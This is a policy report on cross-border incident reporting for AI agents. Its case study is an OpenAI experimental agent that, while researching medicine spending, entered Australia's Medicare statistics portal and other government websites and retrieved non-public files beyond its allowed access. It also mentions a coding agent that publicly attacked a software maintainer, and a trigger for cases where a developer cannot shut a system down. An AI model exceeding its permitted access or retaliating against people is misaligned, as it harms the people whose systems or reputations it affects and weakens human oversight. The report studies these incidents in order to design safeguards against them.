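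*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) adds an example from outside the survey. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to report "illegal content" to the government and to give users a way to report problems. The duty binds providers, but it is triggered by what a system produces, which has little to do with an agent's effects on a hospital or a bank.

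### What governments have promised each other

Governments may share some of what companies tell them. Arnold and Llerena explain that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU if they have a confidentiality agreement. They hope the United States will use this provision. But the article only permits sharing, so a country without such an agreement can't count on a warning.

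The most specific new commitment is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries signed it, including France and Canada, and so did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

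The Call's promise of shared alerts resembles notification under the IHR more than anything in the AI Act does, because governments are among those making it. But the promise has no deadline, so it will be difficult to tell whether a signer has broken it. Three large American companies have promised to share alerts while their own government has not, so a company might warn France about one of its agents before the US government did. For a Google or Meta system, neither the developer nor the US government has made the promise.

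Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His appeal is not binding. Wei and Heim note that a UN advisory group had already called for a global incident reporting system in 2023, and that no international institution had put one into operation by July 2025.

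Political conditions may have improved since then. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU has renewed its push for global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, hoping that the US midterm elections have made agreement easier. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, argued that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack are often international and likely to recur. That is a good reason for governments to warn each other, but it doesn't settle whether the developer's state or the affected state should give the first warning.

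In 2023, the G7's Hiroshima Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that encourages AI developers to share information about incidents with each other and with governments. AI safety institutes cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is concerned mainly with testing. Many of these institutes could contribute technical knowledge after an incident, but Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU's AI Office had the power to act on its test results.

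The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs the closest thing to an international monitoring system for AI incidents. The system searches the web for media reports and classifies them. It has recorded a sharp rise in incidents since January 2025, and a separate, crowdsourced database counted 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Both counts depend on what journalists and volunteers notice, so part of the increase may reflect greater attention. WHO also collects unofficial reports, but it can ask the government concerned to verify them. That government must give a first answer within 24 hours, whereas governments have no such duty to answer the OECD about AI incidents.

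## Can a state detect and stop an AI agent that is built and run abroad?

Australia neither detected nor stopped an agent run by the American company OpenAI that entered a government website in June 2026. The government learned of the breach from OpenAI 83 days later. A rule modelled on the International Health Regulations (IHR) would not have shortened that delay, because the duty falls on the affected state and depends on what that state has noticed. It could have made officials act faster once they knew.

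### The breach of the Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, publishes statistics on medical spending on a website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The fullest account of the breach comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November 2026 at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline.

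The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI was using internally, without all the safeguards of its public products. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), its task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files.

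OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept its access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said the government did not believe the agent had accessed personal information, though the investigation was still going on in November. This is plausible, since *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) describes the portal's contents as non-sensitive. The outcome therefore depended partly on which website the agent happened to enter.

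| Date (Australian eastern time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal. | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach. | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public. | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox. | 84 |
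| 14 September | Staff start checking whether the reported weakness is real. | 87 |
| 15 September | They confirm it, and the agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency. | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach. | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details. | 95 |
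| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach. | 97 |

Albanese dates the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still that day in the United States. The source for the contact on 22 September is a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

Other sites besides the portal were involved. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), a Reuters report, says that at least four Australian government websites were breached. The premier of New South Wales said that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a research database at the state's crime statistics bureau.

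### Why a 24-hour deadline would not have run in June

Suppose a rule like Article 6 of the IHR, which requires a state to give notice within 24 hours of its own assessment, had applied to AI in June. Australia was the affected state, so the duty would have fallen on Australia. But nobody there had noticed anything to assess, so the 24 hours would never have started, and Australia could have gone 83 days without a warning while complying with the rule.

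OpenAI held the logs of its agent's actions, but for up to 54 of those days it did not know about the breach either. It discovered the incident during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after the Hugging Face hack in July. Ax Sharma, a security researcher whom Coker quotes, concluded that if one of the best-resourced AI companies could not see what its agents were doing in real time, other organisations should not expect to.

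A duty on the developer to report within a fixed time would therefore have been useless until August too, unless the developer also had to monitor its agents. After that, it would have made a large difference. The Reuters report suggests that Australia might copy its existing rule that firms must disclose an intrusion within 72 hours. Had OpenAI been under such a deadline from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. By comparison, the delay between OpenAI's email and the prime minister's office hearing of it was nine days.

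According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI waited because it wanted to finish its investigation and then send the agencies a detailed account, but it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Article 6 of the IHR is meant to prevent this kind of delay, but OpenAI had no such duty to report to Australia. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was currently at their discretion, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

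The IHR also require states to build the capacity to detect events, so a similar rule might have led Services Australia to watch the portal more closely. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) describes an audit by the ANAO, Australia's national audit office, that rated the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". According to the ANAO, Services Australia agreed to ten recommendations. But the audit mainly assessed whether the agency could keep working and recover after a major attack, which is a different skill from noticing one odd visitor to a public statistics website, so it is weak evidence that better management would have caught the agent.

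Even immediate detection might not have been enough to stop the agent, which seems to have got in and taken the files within about an hour, before dawn. A human analyst would have had to see the activity, understand it and cut off access in that time. Automated defences would have had a better chance.

### What could have gone faster from 11 September

From 11 September, Australia had something to assess, and an IHR-style duty could have changed several things.

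OpenAI's email arrived early on a Thursday, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia has a cybersecurity operations centre that works day and night, but the email did not reach the centre's analysts, who appear in the timeline only on the following Monday night. The focal points under the IHR deal with this problem for health events. An equivalent contact point for AI incidents would need to be open to foreign companies as well as to other governments, and it would work only if the companies' security teams knew that it existed.

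Applying the IHR's time limits could have sped up escalation. If staff had forwarded the email to a national contact point as soon as they read it, at 2:12 pm on Friday, officials would have had 48 hours to assess the breach and another 24 to notify an international body, making the deadline Monday afternoon, 14 September. In reality, Services Australia began to check the report that Monday, and the prime minister's office heard of it about five days later. Even under these limits, a reluctant government could have taken longer, because the 48 hours are not a firm deadline.

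Besides the problem of speed, officials had difficulty recognising what kind of event they were dealing with. OpenAI's email was about a "security vulnerability", and staff reasonably handled it like a tip about a flaw in a website, first checking whether the flaw was real. The more unusual news, however, was that a company's AI agent had already got in without instructions to do so. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), concludes that the government had well-designed procedures for malicious cyber activity, but not for identifying and responding to a novel incident like this one. Because officials were unsure how novel it was, the government did not consider the wider implications early.

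A source-agnostic rule would probably have helped most here. With a flowchart like the IHR's decision instrument, an Australian official could have told the National Cyber Security Coordinator about the agent without first deciding whether it was malicious, faulty or just badly supervised. Uncertainty about the cause, which slowed the response, would have been a reason to escalate.

It is less clear whether the breach would have passed the rest of the test. It was unusual, and it was international in that an agent that reached Australian websites from abroad could also reach websites in other countries. But the damage was small, so a rule that required serious harm would have excluded it.

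A notification on 14 September could have warned other governments that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website in June, apparently while doing ordinary research. They could have searched their own records for that period and asked OpenAI whether they were affected. According to PM&C, OpenAI and Anthropic later revealed comparable incidents outside Australia, so there were incidents to find. The benefit is uncertain because OpenAI may have been about to contact those countries anyway, and the warning would have come three months after the event.

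Services Australia also did not ask OpenAI for details until 12 days after the company's first email, which had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. A duty to assess the breach within 48 hours would have made that delay hard to defend, since OpenAI had most of the evidence.

### Australia's response

Albanese ordered the review when he announced the breach. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, published the same day, asked for advice on reporting duties, how agencies escalate incidents and what AI companies should have to disclose. They also mentioned Australia's role in work on common global standards for reporting safety incidents.

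On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It published only the recommendations at first, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons, and released the full review later. Much of the wording is cautious. Under Recommendation 3, the government should "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, where an AI system acts against its developer's intentions. The review creates no new duty, as EconoTimes points out.

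Albanese made the firmer commitment, announcing a law and a regulator on the same day. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the law's standards will apply to all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027, so as of December 2026 none of these measures binds a foreign developer.

| Measure | Whom it would bind | Would it reach a foreign developer? | Status in December 2026 |
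|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid notification of incidents to the Australian government | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia | Yes, if it operates there | Bill planned for 2027 |
| Security controls and independent evaluation of models | The same | Yes, if it operates there | Bill planned for 2027 |
| "Failure to prevent" offence | A company that develops a model that causes harm and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it | Possibly | Option under study |
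| Legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses | Nobody; it would protect those who report | It could benefit one | Option under study |
| Stronger baseline defences and fewer systems reachable from the internet | Australian agencies | No | Recommendation accepted |
| Changes to national crisis plans to take account of AI | Australian agencies | No | Agencies to report by the end of 2026 |

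The legal protection is modelled on Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that a company gives them about a cyber incident. The reasoning is similar to that behind no-fault notification under the IHR. The protection fits awkwardly with the proposed offence, because a company that could face prosecution for its model's conduct has a reason to stay silent unless the protection is strong. According to the Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach.

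The planned law would have covered OpenAI, which has many Australian users, but it could easily have missed a developer with no business in Australia whose agent reaches an Australian server over the internet. Recommendation 2 of the review seems to reflect the fact that Australia's influence depends on a company's presence there. It is to encourage AI companies to set up research, training and safety work in the country "to maximise leverage".

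Bot Mutiny lists six obligations that the Australian government is considering for AI companies, including a duty to notify it of incidents. None would require Australia to warn anyone else. If the bill follows this list, Australia will correct the fault that hurt it in 2026, but the next country an agent reaches may still depend on Australia choosing to warn it.

### What an affected state can do without the developer

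The Medicare breach supports a strong objection to territorial duties for AI, that affected states lack the information and control they would need. The review says that developers have the "greatest visibility" of how their models behave. An IHR-style rule would put the first duty on a government that had seen nothing and could not have switched the agent off.

The objection is right about quiet intrusions, but it is much weaker for harm that disrupts something people use, because those people notice. In late November 2026, a cyberattack hit the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, and the government took online welfare and pension services down as a precaution. Four days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the attack was AI-enabled. He did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or an agent had acted on its own (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on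 British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). The government detected and responded to the attack without telling the public which it was, and perhaps without knowing.

Acting alone can disrupt a state's own services. The British services were still offline when Martin reported on 1 December, although payments continued. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* advises boards to accept occasional brief outages of online services so that staff can install fixes quickly. Such outages are easier to accept for a page of statistics than for a hospital's booking system.

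Control is divided in much the same way as information.

| Who | What they can do | In the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| Affected state | Block access, take a service offline, patch it, find out what the exposed files contain, warn others | Services Australia confirmed the weakness and worked on fixing it. |
| Developer | Read the agent's logs, trace where else it went, stop or retrain the model | OpenAI found the breach in its own records. |
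| Deployer | Cancel the task, withdraw the agent's accounts and permissions | OpenAI again, because it was running the agent itself |
| Hosting state | Order a data centre to preserve records or disconnect computers | Disconnection would have come too late by September, when OpenAI had found no continuing access. |

A patch works whoever the intruder is, so an affected state can install one before it has identified the agent. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in October the Australian government took several of its websites offline and urgently patched them after foreign researchers used AI to find flaws in a widely used programming language. Australia needed a warning to do this, but not an AI developer's help. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* (2026) reports that Australia's Signals Directorate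 issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, 80% more than the year before.

None of this stops the agent. If one country closes a weakness, an agent with the same goal may look for the data elsewhere, as this one did when it moved from the Institute of Health and Welfare to the Medicare portal. Blocking one internet address does little if the agent can return from another, and a public website has to accept unknown visitors. Only OpenAI could change the model or its safeguards. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described new internal measures to parliament in October, which Australia could not have taken itself.

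The developer also lacks some of the information. OpenAI could see what its agent had read, but Services Australia was better placed to judge what the files contained, whether anything on the server had changed and who might be harmed if it had. This difference would matter more in a hospital. A log might show that an agent had altered 300 database entries, but only the hospital could tell that they were drug doses.

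The objection therefore works against a duty that falls on affected states alone, but not against a duty to report what the state knows, which is all that the IHR require of a government facing an unexplained outbreak. Some governments are also trying to depend less on developers. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to the UK Parliament, the minister for AI announced a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, on the grounds that the government "cannot rely solely" on the companies to manage the risks.

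### A burden on states that did not build the system

A separate objection is about fairness. OpenAI chose to run an experimental agent on the open internet with reduced safeguards, and Australian officials spent weeks dealing with the consequences. Giving Australia more legal duties in response seems perverse.

*A harder target*, a blog post by geomastery on Australian cyber defence, offers practical support for this view. It argues that a mandate shifts the burden to those least able to bear it, and cites a government review that found that compliance reporting takes scarce security staff away from responding to incidents. The post is about small organisations within one country, but the health capacity gaps of poorer states suggest that the problem could be worse between countries. Australia has a signals agency, an AI Safety Institute and a 24-hour operations centre, and it still took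 nine days to tell its prime minister's office. A small country with a handful of security specialists would probably do worse.

However, states would bear part of this burden even without a treaty. Services Australia had to investigate the breach and repair the portal anyway, and a short notification to an international body would have added perhaps a few hours of work. Much of the preparation is also worth doing for other reasons. The Australian Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* warns that frontier AI increases the danger from old systems and weak security habits, which human criminals also exploit. The additional costs are for a contact point that is always open and staff who can recognise an unusual AI incident. These costs are significant for a poor country, but much smaller than the cost of running hospitals and laboratories that can detect an outbreak.

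A state that reports also benefits, because other states must warn it in turn. Countries with weak detection gain the most from this exchange, because they are the most likely to miss an agent that another government has caught. Its value depends on how much the better-equipped countries find, and in the Medicare case one of them found nothing.

Australia also shares in the profit from AI, as well as the risk. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, OpenAI is a partner in a planned 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney, Anthropic has a local partner for a planned 2.16-gigawatt one in Queensland, and economists expect Australia's data-centre construction to be worth A$150 billion by 2030. These projects need official approval, which gives Australian governments some influence over the companies. Experts in the same report suggested that the breach could make approval harder to get.

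Reporting can also be politically risky. Australia's technology laws had already angered the Trump administration, and Johanna Weaver, a former Australian cyber negotiator at the UN, wondered how the United States would respond if Australia led a campaign for stricter AI rules. A smaller ally might prefer to say nothing about an American company's agent. A routine notification that assigns no blame would make reporting somewhat easier, because the government could say it was only following the rules.

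The fairness objection is most convincing for a country that has no data centres to approve and too few customers to matter to a developer. Such a country would get little from copying Australia's planned law, since a foreign company could ignore it. If the country had to report incidents and received no help in return, a territorial duty would only be a burden. But if its report obliged the developer's government to obtain the logs and share their contents, the duty could give the country information it has no power to demand itself.

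## How could a territorial, source-agnostic duty for AI be written?

A rule could require a state to report any serious or unexplained intrusion into, or disruption of, computer systems that people in its territory rely on, even if nobody yet knows whether AI was involved. The developer, deployer and hosting states would then have to help find the agent and stop it. No published proposal appears to transfer the territorial duty of the International Health Regulations (IHR) to AI, so this report assembles the rule from existing laws and proposals.

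### The closest proposals

Truby's TIME article, *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, comes closest to proposing such a duty. Truby cites the IHR as a model and asks every country to name a 24-hour AI emergency contact point, under a UN coordinator. The proposal also covers emergencies in which officials only suspect AI involvement, because the first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage. But Truby defines an emergency as an extraordinary event that no single country can handle. That threshold is closer to the one for declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) than to the one for notification, which is met much earlier. The article also doesn't specify which state must report.

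Other proposals borrow from the same fields without binding the affected state. Truby's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* relies on due diligence and the prevention of transboundary harm, which are duties of the state of origin. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, draws on pandemic and disaster planning for features such as early warning and standard incident reports.

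### Choosing the link to territory

A rule could attach the duty to any of the four states connected to an agent. The developer state is the easiest to regulate, since few countries have frontier developers and those companies keep records of what their agents do. But a developer has no such records when someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computers. The deployer state can reach whoever gave the agent its task, if that person is known.

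*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2026 case in which an AI coding agent researched a software maintainer who had rejected its code, then publicly attacked the maintainer. The operator and the underlying model both remained unidentified, so if a duty had fallen on the deployer's or developer's state, nobody could have said which government it bound. The maintainer's country would have been much easier to establish.

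Server location is a poor basis for deciding which state must make the first report. A data centre's operator may see little more than a customer renting computers, and the customer can quickly move the agent to another country. The hosting state matters later, when somebody has to preserve records or cut a connection.

The place of effect is the best trigger for a first report, because a government can find out that its own hospitals are in trouble without knowing anything about the agent. But "effect" needs a careful definition. Suppose a hospital in Country D stores its records in a data centre in Country C, and an agent deletes them. The deletion happens in C, but the patients and the doctors who can't find the records are in D. The affected state should therefore be the one where people or organisations rely on the system, which makes D responsible for reporting.

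Several states will often qualify, and each should report what it sees, as the IHR require of every state where an event is occurring. Annex 13, the aviation rule, can put one state in charge of an investigation because an aircraft crashes in one place, but an AI agent can cause trouble in ten countries at once. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law, a crisis network coordinates the response when an incident significantly affects two or more member states or is too much for one of them to handle. The UN's humanitarian system appoints a lead agency for each sector, such as health or telecommunications. AI rules could copy either arrangement, provided the other affected states still had to report.

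The place of effect can decide who reports first, but the other three links are still useful for deciding who must answer. Gomez and colleagues point out that when a system is trained in one country, deployed in a second and causes harm in a third, each authority sees only part of the problem, and the one that sees the harm may have no power over its source. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), governments accepted that frontier models cross borders "in their development, deployment and impact".

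### Whether the state must know that AI was involved

It is easy to write a rule that applies no matter who built or used the system or why it acted as it did. Suppose an agent changes the settings of a city's traffic lights. A criminal may have told it to (misuse), a bug may have garbled its instructions (malfunction), or it may have pursued a goal that its developer never intended (misalignment). The traffic jams are the same in all three cases. Gomez and colleagues considered 27 possible factors for judging incidents and rejected intent, partly because officials can rarely establish it early. They cite the IHR as a precedent.

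It is harder to write a rule that ignores whether AI was involved. Under the IHR, officials only have to recognise that people are ill or could become ill. But they can't tell from failing traffic lights alone whether an AI agent, a human hacker or a worn-out cable is responsible. Drafters therefore have three options.

A duty triggered by **known AI involvement** suits developers, who can check their own records. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes Recommendation 3 of the Australian government's review, which refers to "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". A city's traffic department could not apply either term until somebody had found the AI agent, so a duty on the affected state would start late or never.

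Truby uses suspected AI involvement as the test, and so do Gomez and colleagues in their first criterion. Officials ask whether AI was part of the causal chain and how confident they are in the answer. If they answer "no" with medium or high confidence, they discard the incident. If their confidence is low, they keep it provisionally while they look for evidence. This is a sensible compromise for incidents that already look strange. It works less well when the harm looks ordinary, because an official may, for example, be quite confident but wrong that a software fault caused a traffic light failure.

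A duty covering **any serious event in computer systems** is the only fully source-agnostic option, and parts of EU law already work this way. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks and other financial firms must report major computer failures but need not identify who caused them. Schwab and colleagues find that mature laws of this kind can do more than any of the AI-specific rules they surveyed. For instance, financial rules require firms to combine incidents to find common causes.

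The third option has two drawbacks. It covers many events that have nothing to do with AI, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. This is tolerable, since other countries would also have benefited from a warning about the update. More seriously, the option omits AI harms that involve no intrusion or disruption, such as mass manipulation or deepfakes, and a rule covering those would have to depend on whether AI was involved.

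For agents that act on computer systems, the third option still seems best. Signs of AI involvement would be a detail to add to the report when available, just as the source of a disease is under the IHR. If investigators later ruled out AI, the body that received the report could hand the case to cybersecurity agencies.

### Eight criteria for international escalation

Companies also have reason to want a clear threshold. According to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), Jason Kwon of OpenAI told Australia's parliament in October 2026 that the company had tried to write its own standards for when to notify, but that a law would spare companies from deciding alone.

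Gomez and colleagues, who worked on a taskforce run by Arcadia Impact with the policy institute The Future Society, offer the most detailed test so far. It is a flowchart with three possible outcomes: "escalate" to prompt an international response, "alert" to share information or offer support, or "discard".

| Criterion | What follows from the answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a causal factor? | If not, discard. If unclear, keep the incident provisionally. |
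| 2. Is the system in scope? | Some laws exclude areas such as defence. The framework proposes no exclusions. |
| 3. Does an immediate trigger apply? | If so, escalate, even without confirmed harm. |
| 4. Is the incident part of a pattern? | If so, assess the related incidents together. |
| 5. Is there harm in a relevant category, and is it severe? | Escalate if any category reaches level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale. |
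| 6. Does its spread across borders need international coordination? | Escalate, or in some cases alert. |
| 7. Does irreversible harm have consequences abroad that need coordination? | If so, escalate. |
| 8. Has a near miss or hazard revealed inadequate controls that matter elsewhere? | If so, alert. If not, discard. |

The immediate triggers in the third criterion follow the IHR's list of diseases that states must always notify. There are three:

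- An AI system has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Somebody has copied out the weights of a dangerous model, meaning the numbers that make it work, and nobody has confirmed that the leak is contained.
- The developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct the system or shut it down.

For the fourth criterion, incidents count as related if they share a root cause and fall within a set period. The period is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, 60 for a similar pattern of use, and 90 for a behaviour that appears in different companies' models.

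The team tested the flowchart on ten incidents and on variations of them.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| xAI's Grok generates sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
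| Russian military intelligence funds an influence campaign that uses AI-generated news | Escalate |
| A network of more than 280 websites plants Kremlin-aligned disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
| Researchers enter the exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer | Alert |
| Indian police disrupt an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with AI involvement unconfirmed | Discard |
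| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to select targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly does not alert authorities to violent chats before a school shooting in Canada | Discard |

The team chose the ten cases to cover different kinds of risk, so the split of five escalations, two alerts and three discards is weak evidence of how often real incidents would qualify. Two of the discards also fit poorly with the framework's own rules. The ricin plot was discarded, although cases where AI involvement is unclear should be kept under the first criterion. The targeting systems were discarded for being military, but the second criterion contains no military exclusion.

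The ricin case shows the drawback of requiring AI causation. A poisoning has the same status under the IHR whether or not the poisoner consulted a chatbot, but the AI framework can exclude it because a fact about the chatbot is missing.

### Who can see what

Gomez and colleagues identify three ways in which existing rules may miss incidents when developers are responsible for escalating them.

1. A rule that requires confirmed harm reacts too late to stolen model weights or help with a weapon. The developer may see the danger but has no view of what happens next.
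2. A rule that assesses each incident separately misses harm that builds up over thousands of small cases.
3. A rule written in legal terms, such as an infringement of EU fundamental rights obligations, is difficult to apply under time pressure.

A shorter version of the paper adds harms with no distinct starting event, such as a steady level of psychological harm among a chatbot's users.

The tests also produced some evidence for involving states. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found the Russian influence campaign, which left no signal in any developer's systems. A rule that covered only developers would have missed it, even with a better deadline.

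Developers are better placed than governments to observe the immediate triggers. For example, a government would usually have no way of knowing that someone had copied a foreign company's model weights. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) recommends choosing escalation points according to who can observe what, and when. On that principle, developers should report the three immediate triggers, and affected states should report harm to the services they can see.

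The states' part needs a simpler test than the flowchart. Under DORA, a failure in a critical financial service can count as major if, for example, it affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts over 24 hours, reaches two or more EU countries or costs more than €100,000. These thresholds are easy to apply in one industry but would need rewriting for hospitals and waterworks.

A shortened version of the IHR's decision instrument would be more flexible. Officials could ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexplained, and whether it could affect other countries, and notify if two answers are yes. An attack by a known criminal gang on a single factory would usually not require notification. The Medicare breach would have required it, because the answers to the last two questions were yes.

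### A 24-hour duty on developers

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, sets out what developers would have to do in the United States. Before a company releases a frontier system, it would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that argument. If the company has claimed that its system can't help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, and then finds someone using it against an electricity substation, it has an incident to report.

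The company would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. It would submit a short form describing the events, their effects and its response. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, and afterwards examine the AI system and require all relevant companies to improve their security.

Ortega defends the deadline by comparing it with those in other dangerous industries. US nuclear plants must report events within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and laboratories must report the escape of a genetically engineered organism within 24 hours. These rules also cover near misses. In 2024 a nuclear operator reported that a backup containment structure had been out of service for eight hours, although there was no prospect of a meltdown.

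Ortega acknowledges that a company could reduce its reporting by making fewer claims, and suggests that the agency review each national security case before release. The proposal has larger gaps for a foreign government. It doesn't oblige the agency to warn other countries. It also covers only publicly released systems, so it would not have applied to the experimental agent that entered the Medicare portal, though Ortega notes that the idea could extend to internal use.

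The start of the 24-hour deadline matters as much as its length. In Ortega's proposal, the clock starts at discovery, which may come months after the harm. Under the IHR, it starts when the government finishes its own assessment, which a slow government can postpone. NIS2 avoids that delay by requiring reports in stages. The affected organisation sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. A state could follow the same timetable, starting when its national contact point learns of the event. The first message could then be short and partly wrong, so officials would have less reason to wait until they understood the whole event.

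### Who should receive the reports?

The proposals differ on who should receive reports. Ortega chooses the developer's own government. Truby prefers the UN, because it includes countries from rival alliances and can help those with little AI expertise. Chatham House suggests that the UN's digital technology office could develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty. Such protocols could standardise reports but could not by themselves oblige anyone to send one.

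*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel between only the two leading AI powers. Having fewer members would make coordination easier, but the channel would leave out nearly every country where an agent might cause harm. It could therefore supplement a territorial duty but not replace it.

A small international secretariat linked to national contact points would fit the duty best, and it should probably not be a regulator. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely succeed at both learning from accidents and holding companies responsible, because the prospect of a fine discourages companies from reporting. National regulators could still punish a developer, using evidence they gathered separately.

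Such a secretariat might receive more reports than it could handle. Five governments might describe the same agent, and officials might report every broken website to be safe. Duplicate reports can still add useful information, however. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States, where at least ten other systems feed reports into the aviation regulator's database alongside the main reporting system. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports and added information to another 7% that had also come from elsewhere. The secretariat could give each event a single number and attach later reports to it.

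Trivial reports are a bigger danger, and a badly drafted threshold would encourage them. Read literally, the sixth criterion of Gomez and colleagues would require escalating any incident with confirmed harm in two countries, however slight the harm. Requiring two "yes" answers would help. Counting similar cases as one event would also help, because one faulty agent could otherwise generate a thousand notifications.

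Secrecy is a harder problem, because a report that a ministry's software has an unrepaired flaw would help hackers, and some governments that received it might exploit the flaw themselves. The first notice should therefore say what kind of service is affected, when the problem began and what signs to look for, but not how to exploit the flaw. Technical details could follow once a repair was available, or go only to states that needed them to trace the agent. The proposal for a US-China channel similarly limits exchanges to technical information about incidents and rules out any one-sided advantage.

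This would not satisfy every government. If an intelligence agency had deployed the agent, its government would be unlikely to help identify it, and an affected state might not want to reveal that it had detected the agent. A national security exemption would bring more states into the agreement, but it would also give any of them an excuse not to report. Limiting the exemption to particular details would be safer, because a state would still have to report that a service was failing.

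The central clause of the rule could read:

> Each state must notify the secretariat of an intrusion into, or disruption of, computer systems on which people in its territory rely, if the answer to two of the three questions is yes. It must do so within 24 hours of its contact point learning of the event. This duty applies regardless of who caused the event, where the responsible system was built or is running, and whether anyone knows that AI was involved.

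### One agent and five states

Suppose a developer in Country A builds an agent, and a logistics company in Country B uses it to find cheap delivery slots. The agent runs on rented servers in Country C. It finds a flaw in the booking software that medicine warehouses use and frees up slots by cancelling other companies' deliveries, first in Country D and then in Country E.

| When | What happens |
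|---|---|
| Monday, 08:00 | The agent starts cancelling deliveries in D. |
| Monday, 14:00 | D's contact point learns of the cancellations. |
| Wednesday, 08:00 | The agent starts cancelling deliveries in E. |
| Wednesday, 10:00 | E's contact point learns of them. |
| Wednesday, 12:00 | D traces the activity to a data centre in C and asks C for help. |
| Friday, 12:00 | Without any outside request, the developer in A would discover the problem in its own records. |

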